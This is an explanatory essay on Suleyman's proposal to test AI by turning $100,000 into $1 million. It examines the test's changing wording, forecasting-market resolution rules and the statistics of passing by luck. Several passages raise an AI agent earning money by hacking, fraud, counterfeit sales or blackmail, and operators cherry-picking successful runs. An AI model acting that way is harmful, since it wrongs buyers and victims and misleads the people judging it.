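# Turning a fixed stake into profit as a milestone for AI capability

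## What was proposed, and why?

An earning milestone is a marker of AI progress that a system reaches by earning a set sum of money from a given starting sum, called its stake. Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and now heads Microsoft AI, proposed the best-known one in 2023, when he ran the start-up Inflection AI. He suggested giving an AI $100,000 and seeing whether it could turn the money into $1 million, largely on its own. He calls this the modern Turing test.

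Informed people disagree by decades about how soon AI will transform the economy. The essay *Towards Better Milestones for Monitoring AI Capabilities* recommends naming specific abilities that lie between present systems and human-level AI, so that both sides have something to check before the answer is obvious to everyone. Money is an attractive measure because anyone can read a bank balance. It serves as a proxy for the ability to get things done in the world, which is hard to measure directly.

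The system that takes such a test is an agent, an AI that pursues a goal over many steps using tools such as a browser, email or a bank account, whereas a simple chatbot only answers messages. Suleyman's proposal soon reached forecasting platforms, websites where users assign probabilities to future events and each question is settled as yes or no under written rules. *Will AI make a net income of at least $1 mln*, a question on the platform Manifold, quotes his instruction and specifies that the money the AI "makes" must be net income.

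### Why Suleyman wanted a new test

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing suggested replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game. A judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine, and the machine does well if the judge cannot tell which is which. Suleyman (2023) gives two reasons for wanting a new test in *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million*, an essay published in MIT Technology Review that July. Large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, had arguably passed Turing's test already, and their near-success had not made it clearer what AI could achieve or how it would affect society.

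Whether any machine had really passed the Turing test depended on how hard the judge tried. Fortune's *The Turing test for measuring A.I. intelligence is outdated* credits the chatbot Eugene Goostman with the first pass, in 2014. In response to similar claims, a reader of the engineering site Hackaday wrote that a judge who was actually trying could still easily unmask the chatbots of 2023. Suleyman's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025) maintains that the test has effectively been passed, with hardly anyone remarking on it.

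Suleyman's main complaint is that a pass would tell us little even if everyone agreed on it, so his case does not depend on this dispute. In remarks to Bloomberg that Fortune reproduced, he said the Turing test reveals nothing about what a system can do or understand, whether it has a complex inner monologue, or whether it can plan over long stretches of time. His replacement tests only what a system can do and whether it can plan. He left out understanding and inner life on purpose, writing that he does not want to know "whether the machine is intelligent as such", only whether it can have a meaningful impact in the world.

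### The instruction and the work behind it

The AI would have to act successfully on the instruction "Go make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few ...", with a $100,000 investment. Drafting a strategy and some advertising copy would not be enough, since GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, could already do that. The AI would have to research and design products, deal with manufacturers and logistics hubs, negotiate contracts, and create and run the marketing campaigns. Suleyman is interested in whether an AI can combine these tasks. Each is ordinary office work, and the difficulty is in pursuing one goal through all of them.

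Humans would have a small role, giving approval at various points, opening the bank account and signing the documents. Suleyman's book *The Coming Wave*, written with Michael Bhaskar and published shortly after the essay, distinguishes success with "a few minor human interventions" from success achieved "fully autonomously", which Suleyman expected to take some years longer. The passage is quoted in a review on the Bayesian Investor blog, also titled *The Coming Wave* (2023).

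Running a business competently would probably not be enough to grow the stake tenfold in a few months; the AI needs a product that is unusually profitable or sells very fast. Suppose it borrows nothing and keeps 20 cents of every dollar of sales after all its costs. Each round of buying and selling then multiplies its money by 1.25, so reaching the target takes a little over ten rounds and about $4.5 million in sales. If "a few months" means six, each round, from paying the factory to collecting from customers, can last about two and a half weeks. At a margin of 50 cents on the dollar, it would take only three or four rounds.

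In 2023 Suleyman thought that many of the ingredients already existed. He pointed to AutoGPT, a program that let a language model split a goal into tasks and work through them, and to LangChain, a toolkit for building applications on top of such models. He thought AI systems still lacked hierarchical planning (fitting goals and subgoals into one continuous process), a reliable memory, and access to current data on things like components and shipping. He wrote that a system could pass in as little as two years. But he was uneasy about anyone attempting it, because agents acting in the real world raised security and ethical problems that he called urgent. He wanted a public conversation, and probably a pause, before anyone deployed such a system.

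### What Suleyman says a pass would mean

Most of the world's economic output, he argues, passes in some way through a screen, so an AI that can build a business that way can do much of what any company does. He pictures a system with access to an organization's history and needs that sells, hires, lobbies, plans and arranges manufacturing, while a small team of human managers oversees and double-checks its work. At that point AI would go from a useful extra to "a productive worker of unprecedented scope", and people would begin to feel job losses in earnest.

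He says that, beyond business, the same systems could help win elections and run infrastructure. They could take enemy territory or seize control of a rival's core computer systems, and they would also answer email and arrange birthday parties. He infers this from success at running a shop, and the essay offers little argument for the inference except that an AI able to pursue one complicated aim with light supervision could pursue almost any.

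Suleyman calls this stage artificial capable intelligence, or ACI. *Notes about The Coming Wave by Mustafa Suleyman*, a reader's collection of excerpts, quotes the book's definition of ACI as the point at which AI "can achieve complex goals and tasks with minimal oversight". He places it between the AI of 2023 and artificial general intelligence (AGI), which people often take to mean AI that matches human performance at all tasks. He complained that people in the public debate kept jumping between those two and ignored the stage in the middle, where he expected the practical effects to arrive first.

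The test is meant to show that ACI has arrived. Bhaskar and Suleyman write in their own summary of *The Coming Wave* that an AI that can make a million dollars on the internet by itself "is an ACI". This makes passing sufficient for the label but not necessary, since an AI could presumably have most of the abilities they describe and still fail by picking a product that nobody wants.

For a 2023 newspaper column that Today in the Markets reposted, a science commentator asked Suleyman why he had chosen money, and suggested that a socially useful target, such as a new way of cutting carbon emissions, might have been better. Suleyman defended the million dollars as easy to measure and as a "quick heuristic graspable in a split second". So he chose the figure partly for its value as a public signal, which is a reasonable aim for a warning sign but a different one from precision.

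### How the wording changed

The wording of the test varies between sources. The essay uses "a retail web platform", while the book uses "Amazon", according to the excerpts collected in *Notes about The Coming Wave by Mustafa Suleyman*. Bhaskar and Suleyman, summarizing for a general audience, mention neither a stake nor a deadline. Journalists also described the test loosely. Verdict described an AI growing the money "through a series of investments", which is nearly the opposite of the original idea. The column in Today in the Markets expressly contrasts the test with automated trading, and quotes Suleyman on the market research, product design, logistics and product liability that the AI would have to handle.

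Suleyman's later versions of the test are shorter. In December 2025 he discussed it on a podcast with the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis. *Moonshots EP 216* (2025), a set of notes on the episode, records it as a tenfold return on $100,000, and Diamandis's newsletter *Turn $100K into $1M autonomously* quotes Suleyman asking whether an agent can "deliver a 10X return on investment". In early January 2026 he posted on X that ACI was the next big milestone he was watching for on the way to AGI. Telecomlive's *Microsoft AI CEO Mustafa Suleyman has a 'test' for Sam Altman* reproduces the post, in which he asks, "Can an agent take $100k and legally turn it into $1M?" Agarwal (2026) reported the post on 6 January in *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million*.

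| Date | Where the wording appears | How the AI must earn the money | Deadline | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Fortune, on the forthcoming book | Devise a product, plan an online business, find manufacturers, list the item | None | None |
| July 2023 | Essay by Suleyman | On a retail web platform | A few months | Humans approve some points, open the account and sign |
| 2023 | The book, as excerpted in *Notes about The Coming Wave by Mustafa Suleyman* | On Amazon | A few months | Some human help with formalities |
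| December 2025 | Podcast, as quoted in *Turn $100K into $1M autonomously* | Any tenfold return | None | None |
| January 2026 | Post on X, as reproduced by Telecomlive | Any legal way | None | Legality |

The word "legally" rules out fraud, which the 2023 instruction did not, although a human who approves the plans and signs the contracts would presumably have stopped the worst of it. The other changes make the test less specific. Now that the retail platform is gone, an agent could trade shares, speculate in cryptocurrency or sell software without ever speaking to a manufacturer. The text also no longer mentions the human's role, so it is unclear how much help is allowed.

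Suleyman may have been shortening his old test for a post on X rather than revising it. But people quote the short version, and taken literally it is a different test. An AI could pass the 2026 version by multiplying money without running the particular kind of business that the 2023 version required.

### The first objections

Criticism began in June 2023, before the essay was out, when only press accounts of the book were available. Hackaday raised the most obvious objection: "By that measure, most of us aren't intelligent, either." Few people could turn $100,000 into $1 million in a few months, and nobody concludes that the rest cannot think. This objection is decisive against a test of intelligence. Suleyman's answer, in effect, is that he is not testing intelligence, and a marker of unusual capability may reasonably be one that most people would fail to reach. The objection still applies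 to how failures are interpreted. If able humans routinely fail the test, an AI's failure is weak evidence about whether it can do the work of an able human.

Hackaday also thought that a spreadsheet script could pass by studying the performance of mutual funds and then waiting. This is correct if there is no deadline, and an investor could do it without a script by buying an index fund, which holds a broad slice of the market. At a steady return of 10 percent a year, $100,000 becomes $1 million in about 24 years. At 7 percent, it takes about 34 years.

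"A few months" shuts that route completely. In six months the fund growing at 10 percent a year would add roughly $5,000, whereas the test demands growth of about 47 percent a month. Hackaday's version of the test had no deadline in it, so the criticism was fair when its writers made it and the essay then met it. The post of January 2026 lets it back in. Read literally, an agent could buy an index fund tomorrow, do nothing else, and pass some time around 2050. (A deadline does not deal with the reckless bet that happens to pay off. If anything it favors such bets, because slow and steady methods can no longer reach the target.)

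Other critics disliked what the test rewards. Gizmodo's *DeepMind Co-Founder Wants the 'New Turing Test'* granted that an AI might come up with a product that sells, but asked whether the product would be good or help anyone, and whether that would even matter if the goal were a million dollars. The columnist in Today in the Markets called the idea clever and a useful objective measure, but thought it reflected a technology culture that venerates profit above social usefulness. The columnist also worried that engineers tend to work toward whatever tests the industry sets. Both objections concern whether profit is a wise goal to promote, and neither shows that the test would fail to detect capability.

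The columnist also had a sharper worry about timing. Suleyman offers the test as a warning that a new phase has begun, but if a pass means what he says, the systems will already be operating freely in the economy by the time it happens, and people may not be able to do much about them.

A commenter under the Hackaday article raised a more practical difficulty, betting that most people would cheat by quietly reading the test as whether a human who follows an AI's instructions can turn $100,000 into $1 million. That is much easier to arrange than what Suleyman described, but the two can look alike from the outside because both involve an AI, a human with a bank account and, at the end, a million dollars.

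## How do forecasting platforms turn the proposal into a yes or no question?

The written rules for settling a forecasting question, called its resolution criteria, have to specify in advance whether a human who merely follows an AI's instructions can pass the test on its behalf. This is mainly covered by the autonomy clause, the part about what humans may do for the AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, a column on prediction markets, describes resolution criteria as the small print. They can affect a forecast more than anything the forecaster knows about AI. One reader of Astral Codex Ten gave estimates from 5 to 80 percent for whether an AI-created song would reach the top 20, depending on whether things like a human composition with an AI voice would count.

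### Four questions compared

Two platforms host versions of the test. Metaculus collects probabilities from its users and combines them into one community prediction. On Manifold, users bet against each other with a play currency called mana, and the price of a bet serves as the probability.

The Metaculus question, Spirit59's *Will AI successfully act on the instruction, "Go make $1 million"* (2024), is the closest to Suleyman's proposal. Its title repeats his sentence almost unchanged, and it adds a deadline of January 1, 2030. The Manifold question *Will AI make a net income of at least $1 mln* keeps his stake and his retail platform, but allows 12 months and requires a published report by August 2026. Manifold's *Will an AI autonomously earn more than $10,000 not through financial trading* sets a far smaller target but requires the AI to earn more than 100 times its stake, a far larger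 multiple than Suleyman's.

Terminator2, an AI agent that trades on Manifold, wrote the last of the four questions, *Will an AI agent run a profitable (>10% ROI) prediction market portfolio*, and bets on its answer. The question sets a rate of return but no stake or sum to earn, so it isn't strictly an earning milestone. It still has the same problems with autonomy and accounting, and there is an actual dispute over the accounting.

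| | Metaculus, $1 million (title) | *Will AI make a net income of at least $1 mln* | Manifold, $10,000 | Terminator2, portfolio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stake | $100,000 | At most $100,000 | At most $100, plus an internet connection | None set |
| Target | "Make $1 million" | Net income of at least $1 million | More than $10,000 earned | Return above 10%, with positions in at least 10 markets |
| Period | "A few months", before January 1, 2030 | 12 months, reported by August 2026 | By 2026 | By December 31, 2026 |
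| Autonomy clause | Not in the title | Minimal human intervention; the AI is the final decision-maker | A task as abstract as "go and earn money"; no direct human intervention | The agent decides on the bets; a human using AI tools does not count |
| Permitted human acts | Not in the title | Paid or voluntary work; acts that the law reserves for humans | Hired services; acts that the law reserves for humans | None listed |
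| Barred income | Anything earned off a retail web platform | Anything earned off a retail web platform | Financial trading, betting, gambling, theft | Anything except trading gains on prediction markets |
| Legality | Not in the title | No clause | Transactions must be voluntary | No clause |
| Evidence | Not in the title | A credible article, paper, company blog post or similar | Confirmation that the earner is an AI | A public track record |
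| Who decides | Metaculus administrators | The question's creator | The question's creator | Terminator2 |

The Manifold question on net income is slightly inconsistent, because its title still has "a few months" while its criteria allow a year. To turn $100,000 into $1.1 million, an AI has to grow its money by 49 percent a month over six months, or by 22 percent a month over 12 months.

### What counts as making $1 million?

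The $1 million could refer to sales, the final account balance, or profit. Fortune described the test as turning $100,000 in seed money into $1 million. That final balance includes the original stake, so the AI needs a profit of only $900,000. A net income of $1 million would leave it with $1.1 million, assuming nobody withdraws money along the way. People who talk about a "million-dollar business" often mean revenue, which is much easier to reach than either.

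Suppose the shop that keeps 20 cents of every dollar of sales puts all its money back into stock each time.

| What has to reach $1 million | Total sales | Profit | Final balance | Rounds of buying and selling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1 million | $200,000 | $300,000 | 4.9 |
| Final balance | $4.5 million | $900,000 | $1 million | 10.3 |
| Net income | $5 million | $1 million | $1.1 million | 10.7 |

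On the revenue reading, the shop passes in under half the time and doesn't need to make a profit. It could sell goods for $1 million that cost it $1.05 million, lose half its stake, and still pass. The other two readings are close, but a final balance of $1.05 million would satisfy Fortune's wording and fail Manifold's.

Taxes widen the gap because accountants normally subtract them when calculating net income. At the US federal corporate rate of 21 percent, a company would need about $1.27 million of profit before tax to have $1 million of net income. It is unclear from the Manifold question whether its creator intended this.

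In the Metaculus title, "make" most naturally means profit, since someone who makes a million dollars has usually gained that amount. But the meaning could be disputed, and Metaculus has had trouble with single words before. Its *FAQ* discusses a question about when a fusion reactor would reach "ignition", which administrators could not settle as written because researchers define ignition differently for different methods.

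A final balance also depends on which assets the AI holds. Truth Terminal, a chatbot with its own cryptocurrency wallet, owned about 1.93 million units of a token, which at 52 cents each were worth about $1 million on paper. Tech Policy Press' *The rise and fall and rise again of the first AI agent* discusses whether it could have sold them without moving the price, and concludes that it could probably have realized a good part of the value. This is less of a problem for a question about net income, although it still arises if a shop has a lot of unsold stock.

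### Who pays for the AI?

Neither the Metaculus title nor any of the three Manifold texts mentions compute cost, the cost of running the AI model. Counting it can change the answer. Suppose a shop run by an AI makes a profit of $1.04 million in a year before paying for the model, and the model's work would cost $60,000 at the developer's list prices. If the shop pays that bill, its net income is $980,000 and the answer is no. If the developer runs the experiment on its own servers, there may be no bill, and then the answer is yes. The developer could also charge the shop only what the computing cost, perhaps $20,000. That would leave a profit of $1.02 million, and the answer would be yes.

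The strict reading seems fairer, because a human business would normally count its manager's wages as an expense. The term "net income" also supports this reading, since it ordinarily means what is left after all of a business's expenses. But the strict reading applies only if the question's creator decides that the model is an expense of the shop and not part of the experiment.

With a stake of $100, compute cost matters even more. The $10,000 question allows no resources beyond the stake and an internet connection, so, taken literally, the agent must pay for its own compute out of the $100. As a rough guide, the title of *79 days 2370 spent 50 earned* (samiopenlife, 2026), from a blog in the name of an AI agent, implies average spending of 30 a day, apparently in dollars. At that rate the stake would run out on the fourth day. If the operator may pay for the model instead, the question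 becomes much easier and loses most of its economic meaning, because someone could spend $15,000 on compute to earn $10,500 and the question would still resolve yes.

### How much may humans do?

Suleyman's essay let a human approve decisions at various points, as long as the AI did all the work. The Manifold question *Will AI make a net income of at least $1 mln* nearly reverses this. It lets the AI employ people, contract with them or use volunteers, but the AI "should be the final decision-maker". The AI can hire a designer if it then decides for itself whether the design is good enough. It can even hire someone to make that decision, or poll people, as long as it approves the procedure.

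The two rules give different answers in ordinary cases. Suppose an owner reads every supplier contract before signing and once refuses a bad one. Suleyman's essay allows this. The Manifold rule may not, because the owner has overruled the final decision-maker, and the only acts the question expressly permits owners to perform are those the law requires of a human. Signing a contract may be such an act, but refusing to sign one usually isn't.

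Suppose an AI spends $20,000 of its stake on an experienced marketing agency and accepts every proposal the agency makes. The AI satisfies the Manifold rule because it made all the final decisions, although the agency did the skilled work. There is a decent argument for counting this, since human managers get credit for hiring well and reliably picking good agencies is a valuable ability. The argument is weaker if the AI would have accepted any proposal from anyone, and a list of approvals doesn't show whether it would have. A judge would want to see cases where the AI was right to reject or change a proposal.

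Volunteers create a problem similar to the one with compute. A well-publicized experiment might attract skilled people who help for fun. If they give 1,000 hours that would have cost $50 each, the shop receives $50,000 of work that its accounts don't record as an expense.

The creator of the $10,000 question on Manifold was less careful about hired help. A user asked whether humans could perform acts that the law requires a human to perform, and to what extent the AI could hire people for tasks such as handling physical objects. The creator replied only "Yes," which allows hiring but leaves its extent open. The criteria had already ruled out direct human intervention, which presumably means people who step in uninvited rather than people the AI engages.

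That question deals better with the help an AI gets before it starts. It requires a task as abstract as "go and earn money", which rules out giving the AI a 40-page business plan to execute. The net income question has no such rule and could exclude the plan only under the phrase "minimal human intervention". Neither text covers an operator who builds the same expertise into the software around the model, for instance by supplying a list of reliable factories.

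### Curious customers and illegal goods

Some people will buy from an AI because it is an AI. The agent behind samiopenlife sells a collection of six essays on AI identity and memory for $5 and asks readers for support. Ignoring fees, it would need just over 2,000 sales to earn more than $10,000. An experiment covered in the newspapers could sell that many copies even if the essays were mediocre. Earning $1 million the same way would take 200,000 buyers, so novelty is a much bigger problem for the small milestone than for the large one.

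The portfolio question excludes these sales because it counts only trading gains. The other two Manifold questions and the Metaculus title don't exclude them, and it isn't obvious that they should. Real buyers are paying real money, and human sellers often use their own stories to attract buyers too. But the income depends on AI sellers being rare, so it is poor evidence that the AI could earn a living once they are common. Donations are more doubtful. The $10,000 question requires transactions between the AI and another party, and a gift might count as one, but few people would say that the AI had earned it.

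The obvious way to keep people from buying out of curiosity is to hide that the seller is an AI. The $10,000 question allows this, because the AI can work under a pseudonym as long as someone confirms that the earner is an AI. If the confirmation comes after the sales, curiosity cannot distort them. A public experiment with a running scoreboard is easier to check, but it attracts curious buyers.

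A user asked the same creator whether $10,000 from a hack would count and whether the money had to come legally. The creator replied that it must be "a voluntary transaction, earning and not stealing". This rules out the hack, but a voluntary sale can still be illegal. An AI that sold counterfeit handbags or unlicensed medicines to willing buyers would meet the creator's condition but fail the version of the test that Suleyman posted in 2026, which includes the word "legally". The net income question has no clause on legality, so its creator would have to rely on the intentions behind Suleyman's essay. Metaculus also hosts a question that is specifically about a crime, namely whether someone will report that an AI has successfully blackmailed a person for more than $1,000.

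The $10,000 question bars trading and gambling because anyone who runs enough agents will see some of them win by chance.

### What proof would be enough?

A yes requires proof that the money is there and that the AI was in charge. A bank statement can establish the balance but doesn't show who chose the products. The agent's logs can show that, though they don't cover what the business spent elsewhere. Both records are normally private, and a company with a profitable AI shop has good reason not to release them, because competitors could copy its methods.

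The net income question can be resolved with a credible media article, research paper, company blog post or something similar, so the only evidence of success could come from the company that built the system. Metaculus has a stricter standard for questions that use the phrase "credible source". The phrase covers published journalism, academic work and statements by an authoritative source with specific knowledge of the matter, but only if there is no significant controversy about whether the information is correct. It generally excludes unsourced claims on blogs and social media. A company's own announcement might qualify as authoritative, but not once outsiders seriously disputed it, as they probably would with a claim this prominent.

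Question writers also have to decide whether the deadline applies to the AI's success or to the report of it. The Manifold question requires a report by August 2026, so an AI that reached the target in July 2026 would not count if its owner published in October. "By August" is also unclear, because it may or may not include August itself, and Metaculus advises question writers to use "before" for this reason. The Metaculus question requires the AI to succeed before midnight UTC at the start of January 1, 2030. Resolution is scheduled for January 3, though Metaculus treats such dates as estimates and could wait longer for evidence. If an owner kept a success secret until 2031, the "no" would presumably stand, because Metaculus's test for reopening a resolution is whether it was wrong on the information available at the time.

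A "no" therefore means only that nobody produced an acceptable report, and an AI may still have earned the money without publicity.

If a question asked whether any AI anywhere had turned a fixed stake into profit, nobody could establish a "no". Metaculus once asked whether any prediction market would cause its users to lose at least $1 million through things like hacking or scams. To answer "no", administrators would have had to do an absurd amount of research or treat silence in the press as proof, so they threw the question out. They also worry that if forecasters learn a question can end only as "yes" or as void, they will have reason to forecast "yes" whatever they believe. Manifold's net income question avoids this problem because it asks for a prominent report, and it is fairly easy to check that none exists.

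When Metaculus can't resolve a question as yes or no, it resolves it as Ambiguous if the facts are unclear, and annuls it if the facts are clear but the question is poorly defined. A question about whether an AI has earned a given sum could end either way. If a company announced that its AI had made $1 million of profit, and nobody could find out how much its employees had helped, the question would resolve as Ambiguous. If everyone agreed that an AI had sold $1 million of goods at a profit of $200,000, but the criteria didn't say whether "make" referred to sales or profit, the question would be annulled.

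An unclear case can end a question early. Metaculus asked whether at least 100 Russian troops would enter Kyiv before the end of 2022. Some clearly entered in February, but there was no firm evidence that 100 had. The question could then end only as "yes" or Ambiguous, so administrators closed it before the year ended. By the same logic, a disputed success in 2027 could close a question meant to run until 2030.

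Some related questions depend on facts that are easier to observe. *When will the first company with a market cap above the given amount be openly run by an AI CEO?* (will_aldred, 2024) has thresholds of $1 billion and $1 trillion. The word "openly" means that no one has to uncover a secret, but whether a company admits to having an AI in charge depends on law and fashion as well as on the AI's ability. Manifold's *Will there be a billion-dollar company with only one person by 2040?* is about the number of people instead. One commenter asked what would happen if a firm had fewer than one person because an AI did all the work, and another replied that only the number of humans on the payroll mattered, so an owner would make no difference. A payroll is easier to check than an AI's autonomy, but it would leave out outside contractors, however many there were.

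### Who decides?

On Metaculus, only administrators can resolve a question, and they follow the written criteria wherever possible. The background section does not normally affect the resolution, so if an author quoted Suleyman's essay there but left its limits on human help out of the criteria, those limits would not apply. Metaculus compares the criteria to a legal contract. If two careful readers interpret them differently, one will get a bad score through no fault of their own.

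Manifold lets whoever wrote a question decide how it resolves. Under its *FAQ*, creators are free to use their judgment, and moderators step in only in exceptional circumstances. Manifold's guidance for moderators tells them to correct a blatant error, meaning one that everyone agrees is wrong under the criteria. If the creator's decision is defensible, "even if poorly", moderators can comment but must not change it.

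The creator of the net income question wants the answer to follow "the spirit of the fragment" from Suleyman's essay, which leaves room for judgment. Suppose an AI earns $1 million by selling a downloadable file of knitting patterns on a retail site. It meets the requirements for the sum, the stake and the platform, but it has never dealt with a manufacturer or a logistics hub, which the essay describes as part of the job. A creator who thinks the spirit is about pursuing a complicated goal in the real world might answer no, while one who thinks that finding a product without factories was the AI's cleverest decision might answer yes.

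A clause like this lets a question be judged by its spirit, which makes it rarer for someone to foresee an event correctly and lose the bet on a technicality. Prediction markets now have a vulgar word, "rulescuck", for a person this happens to. But the clause also means that people are forecasting the creator's opinion as well as the progress of AI. Adding more text doesn't fully solve the problem either. *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful*, an essay on LessWrong, points out that Metaculus moderators review and often rewrite questions before launch, that many questions still resolve ambiguously, and that the extra detail makes them slower to write and understand. For this test, a mixture seems best, with exact rules for the money and some discretion over autonomy, which is harder to define.

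A creator's discretion in resolving a market is harder to accept when the creator has bet on the result. Terminator2 bet on "yes" in the market that it will resolve. It disclosed the bet, and Manifold allows this and even suggests betting on one's own success to stay motivated. If a creator profits greatly from an ambiguous resolution, moderators are supposed to give the creator the benefit of the doubt the first time, with a warning, unless the fraud is very obvious.

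So far Terminator2 has been stricter than its bet would suggest. When a user asked whether Dagonet, a successful trading bot on Manifold, had already settled the question, Terminator2 called it the strongest candidate but declined to resolve the question. Dagonet's account showed total deposits of minus 287,000 mana, a figure that combined trading gains with loans, bonuses and withdrawals. Its 138-day betting streak was strong evidence that a program was trading, but did not prove that no human was directing it. In February 2026 a clarification to the criteria confirmed that only trading profit counts.

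That clarification was necessary because an agent can increase its balance without any skill. A new user gets 1,000 mana free, then a daily bonus for making at least one prediction, which starts at 5 mana and rises to 25. An agent that broke even on every bet would collect 700 mana in bonuses in its first 30 days, increasing its balance by 70 percent. The rule still doesn't specify what to divide the profit by. Suppose an agent starts with 1,000 mana, reuses it to place bets totaling 20,000 over the year, and gains 500. Its return is 50 percent on the mana it started with but 2.5 percent on the "total mana/currency invested", the phrase in the original criteria. Terminator2 later wrote of "invested capital", which could mean either.

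A question's creator who has a stake in the outcome can let judges decide it. On Manifold, the creator of *Will AI Research Be Mostly Autonomous By June 1 2027?* has a $1,000 bet on "no" with the founder of Archivara, and also trades in the market, but has agreed to follow the votes of three judges whom both sides accepted beforehand. The judges will review 20 leading AI papers and decide, for each, whether an AI agent did most of the research after receiving a single high-level goal. Metaculus can similarly give a named person or group, called a Resolution Council, the authority to settle a question, but it reserves this for questions it thinks could be among the most important 1 percent on the site. A council for an earning milestone could sign a confidentiality agreement and read the bank statements alongside the logs, which no forecaster on either platform can do.

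## Could an AI pass by luck?

An AI could pass by luck, but the chance is at most about one in ten per attempt. An AI with no business sense can take its $100,000 to a casino or any volatile market and keep betting until it has $1 million or nothing. One of the Manifold questions bars trading and gambling for this reason, but Suleyman's 2026 wording allows any legal method. The strength of a pass as evidence therefore depends on how often a gambler would pass and how many gamblers tried.

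### The most that luck can do

Start with fair bets, which on average neither gain nor lose money. An AI that stakes $40,000 on a coin toss ends up $40,000 richer or $40,000 poorer with equal probability, so its expected wealth (the average over everything that could happen) stays the same. The AI can vary its bets and quit whenever it likes, but it can't foresee the next toss, so no betting system raises the average. The mathematician Siegrist, in *How to Gamble If You Must*, derives this from the equation

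E(Xₙ) = E(Xₙ₋₁) + (2p − 1) E(Yₙ)

where Xₙ is the gambler's wealth after n bets, Yₙ is the size of the nth bet, and p is the chance of winning it. If p is one half, the last term is zero and expected wealth never moves from the stake, s.

Now suppose the AI stops if it reaches a target T, which happens with probability P. When it succeeds it has T. When it fails it has at least zero, because it can't borrow. Its expected wealth is therefore at least P × T. But its expected wealth is s, so P × T can't be more than s, and

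P ≤ s / T

For a stake of $100,000 and a target of $1 million, the limit is 10 percent. If the $1 million must be net income on top of the stake, the target is $1.1 million and the limit is about 9.1 percent.

Siegrist's article explains results from a 1965 book by Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage, and compares timid play with bold play. In timid play the gambler makes the same small bet every time. In bold play she bets everything she has, or just enough to reach the target if that is less. In a fair game both succeed with probability exactly s/T, the starting stake divided by the target, because her average final wealth equals her stake and she ends with either the target or nothing. But bold play is much faster. Starting from $100,000, an AI that bets $1,000 at a time needs 90,000 bets on average to reach either $1 million or zero, while bold play needs an average of two. With only a few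 months available, a gambling AI would bet boldly. Three wins in a row would take it to $800,000. It would then bet only the missing $200,000, so if it lost it would still have $600,000 and could try again.

The limit rises slightly, to 10.5 percent, if the AI can earn 10 percent a year in an index fund for six months. Borrowing can raise it more. If the AI adds an unsecured loan of $100,000 that it doesn't have to repay if it loses, it gambles with $200,000 and needs $1.1 million to repay the loan and keep $1 million. Its chance of success is then up to 18 percent, because the lender bears part of the risk. Leverage on an exchange usually doesn't raise the limit, because the exchange closes a losing position before the trader owes more than the account holds. It only makes large bets easier to place. At 20 times leverage, a 5 percent price move either doubles the money or loses all of it.

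### Fees and real edges

Most real bets are slightly unfair, because casinos have a house edge and exchanges charge fees. A few traders have an edge of their own. Siegrist's formulas give the following chances of turning $100,000 into $1 million, with no deadline.

| How the AI bets | Red at US roulette (wins 47.4%) | Fair coin (wins 50%) | Slight edge (wins 51%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boldly | 8.2% | 10% | 10.8% |
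| $10,000 at a time | 0.005% | 10% | 34% |
| $1,000 at a time | Practically zero | 10% | 98% |

Dubins and Savage proved that no strategy beats bold play when the odds are unfavorable. Each bet loses money on average, so the gambler should make as few as possible. Even at roulette, bold play keeps most of the 10 percent chance. When the odds are favorable, the gambler should bet small instead, and small enough bets make success almost certain.

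But small bets take time. The trader that wins 51 percent of its bets needs an average of about 44,000 bets of $1,000, or 240 a day for six months. If it can't find that many opportunities, it has to raise its bets, and at $10,000 each it will probably fail. If it bets boldly, its chance of success is 10.8 percent, compared with 10 percent for an AI with no edge. A test with a tight deadline can therefore miss skill as well as reward recklessness.

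### Many attempts and one announcement

If 22 gamblers bet independently and each has a 10 percent chance of passing, the probability that all of them fail is 0.9 to the 22nd power, or 9.8 percent. So there is about a 90 percent chance that at least one passes. Seven gamblers are enough to make a pass more likely than not. An operator who used 22 gamblers to fake a breakthrough would need $2.2 million for the stakes, but would get it back on average if the bets were fair, so the expected cost is only the fees.

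When the stake is small, almost anyone can afford enough attempts that one will probably succeed by luck. A gambler has about a 1 percent chance of turning $100 into $10,100. But if 231 gamblers try, there is a 90 percent chance that at least one succeeds, and their stakes total only $23,100.

Many attempts can also happen without anyone organizing them. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (2026) reports that over 17,000 agents had been launched on Virtuals, a cryptocurrency platform, by September 2025. Most had little ability to trade on their own. But if 1 percent of them had made fair bets aiming for a tenfold gain, about 17 should have succeeded, and each owner could have truthfully said that the agent had tried only once.

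However, copies of one model do not bet independently. In DX Terminal Pro, an event in early 2026, agents traded cryptocurrency with their users' money. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1,544 of the 3,454 active agents bought the same token within one hour. In the extreme case, 22 copies all make the same bets, so there is a 10 percent chance that all of them succeed and a 90 percent chance that none do. This makes it harder to get a pass by running many copies. It also means that several passes by the same model in the same weeks may reflect a single piece of luck.

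Suppose a capable system would pass half the time and a gambler a tenth of the time. If an operator announces one run in advance and it passes, the result is five times as probable for a capable system as for a gambler. Now suppose the operator secretly makes 20 runs and announces one success. A capable system would almost certainly pass at least once, but a gambler would do so 88 percent of the time. The ratio falls to about 1.14 to 1, so the announcement provides almost no evidence of capability. If the operator published all 20 results and they showed one success and 19 failures, the evidence would favor gambling by about 14,000 to 1.

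Requiring three passes in five announced runs distinguishes skill from luck much better than requiring only one. A gambler would meet this requirement about 0.9 percent of the time and the capable system 50 percent, a ratio of about 58 to 1. Someone who initially thought that 1 in 20 such systems was capable should put the chance that a system is capable at 21 percent after one announced pass, less than 6 percent after one success picked from 20 runs, and 75 percent after three passes in five announced runs. The runs would have to take place at different times or in different markets to count as independent.

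A 50 percent pass rate for a capable system is a generous assumption for a test this hard. If the rate is one in five, a capable system is just twice as likely to produce a single announced pass as a system relying on luck. The three-in-five standard raises that ratio to only about 7 to 1, and a capable system would meet the standard about 6 percent of the time, so repetition only partly makes up for the low pass rate.

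Selective reporting already happens in AI finance. *Auditing LLM Alpha-Factor Mining* (He, 2026) examined a project in which AI wrote formulas meant to predict share prices. The project's released catalogue of 1,837 formulas showed no failures on new data because it included only formulas with positive results on that data. The audit also covered a fuller pool from the project, in which 252 of the 923 formulas that could be scored had negative results. The other 671 had positive results, but simple, untrained formulas also tended to have positive results.

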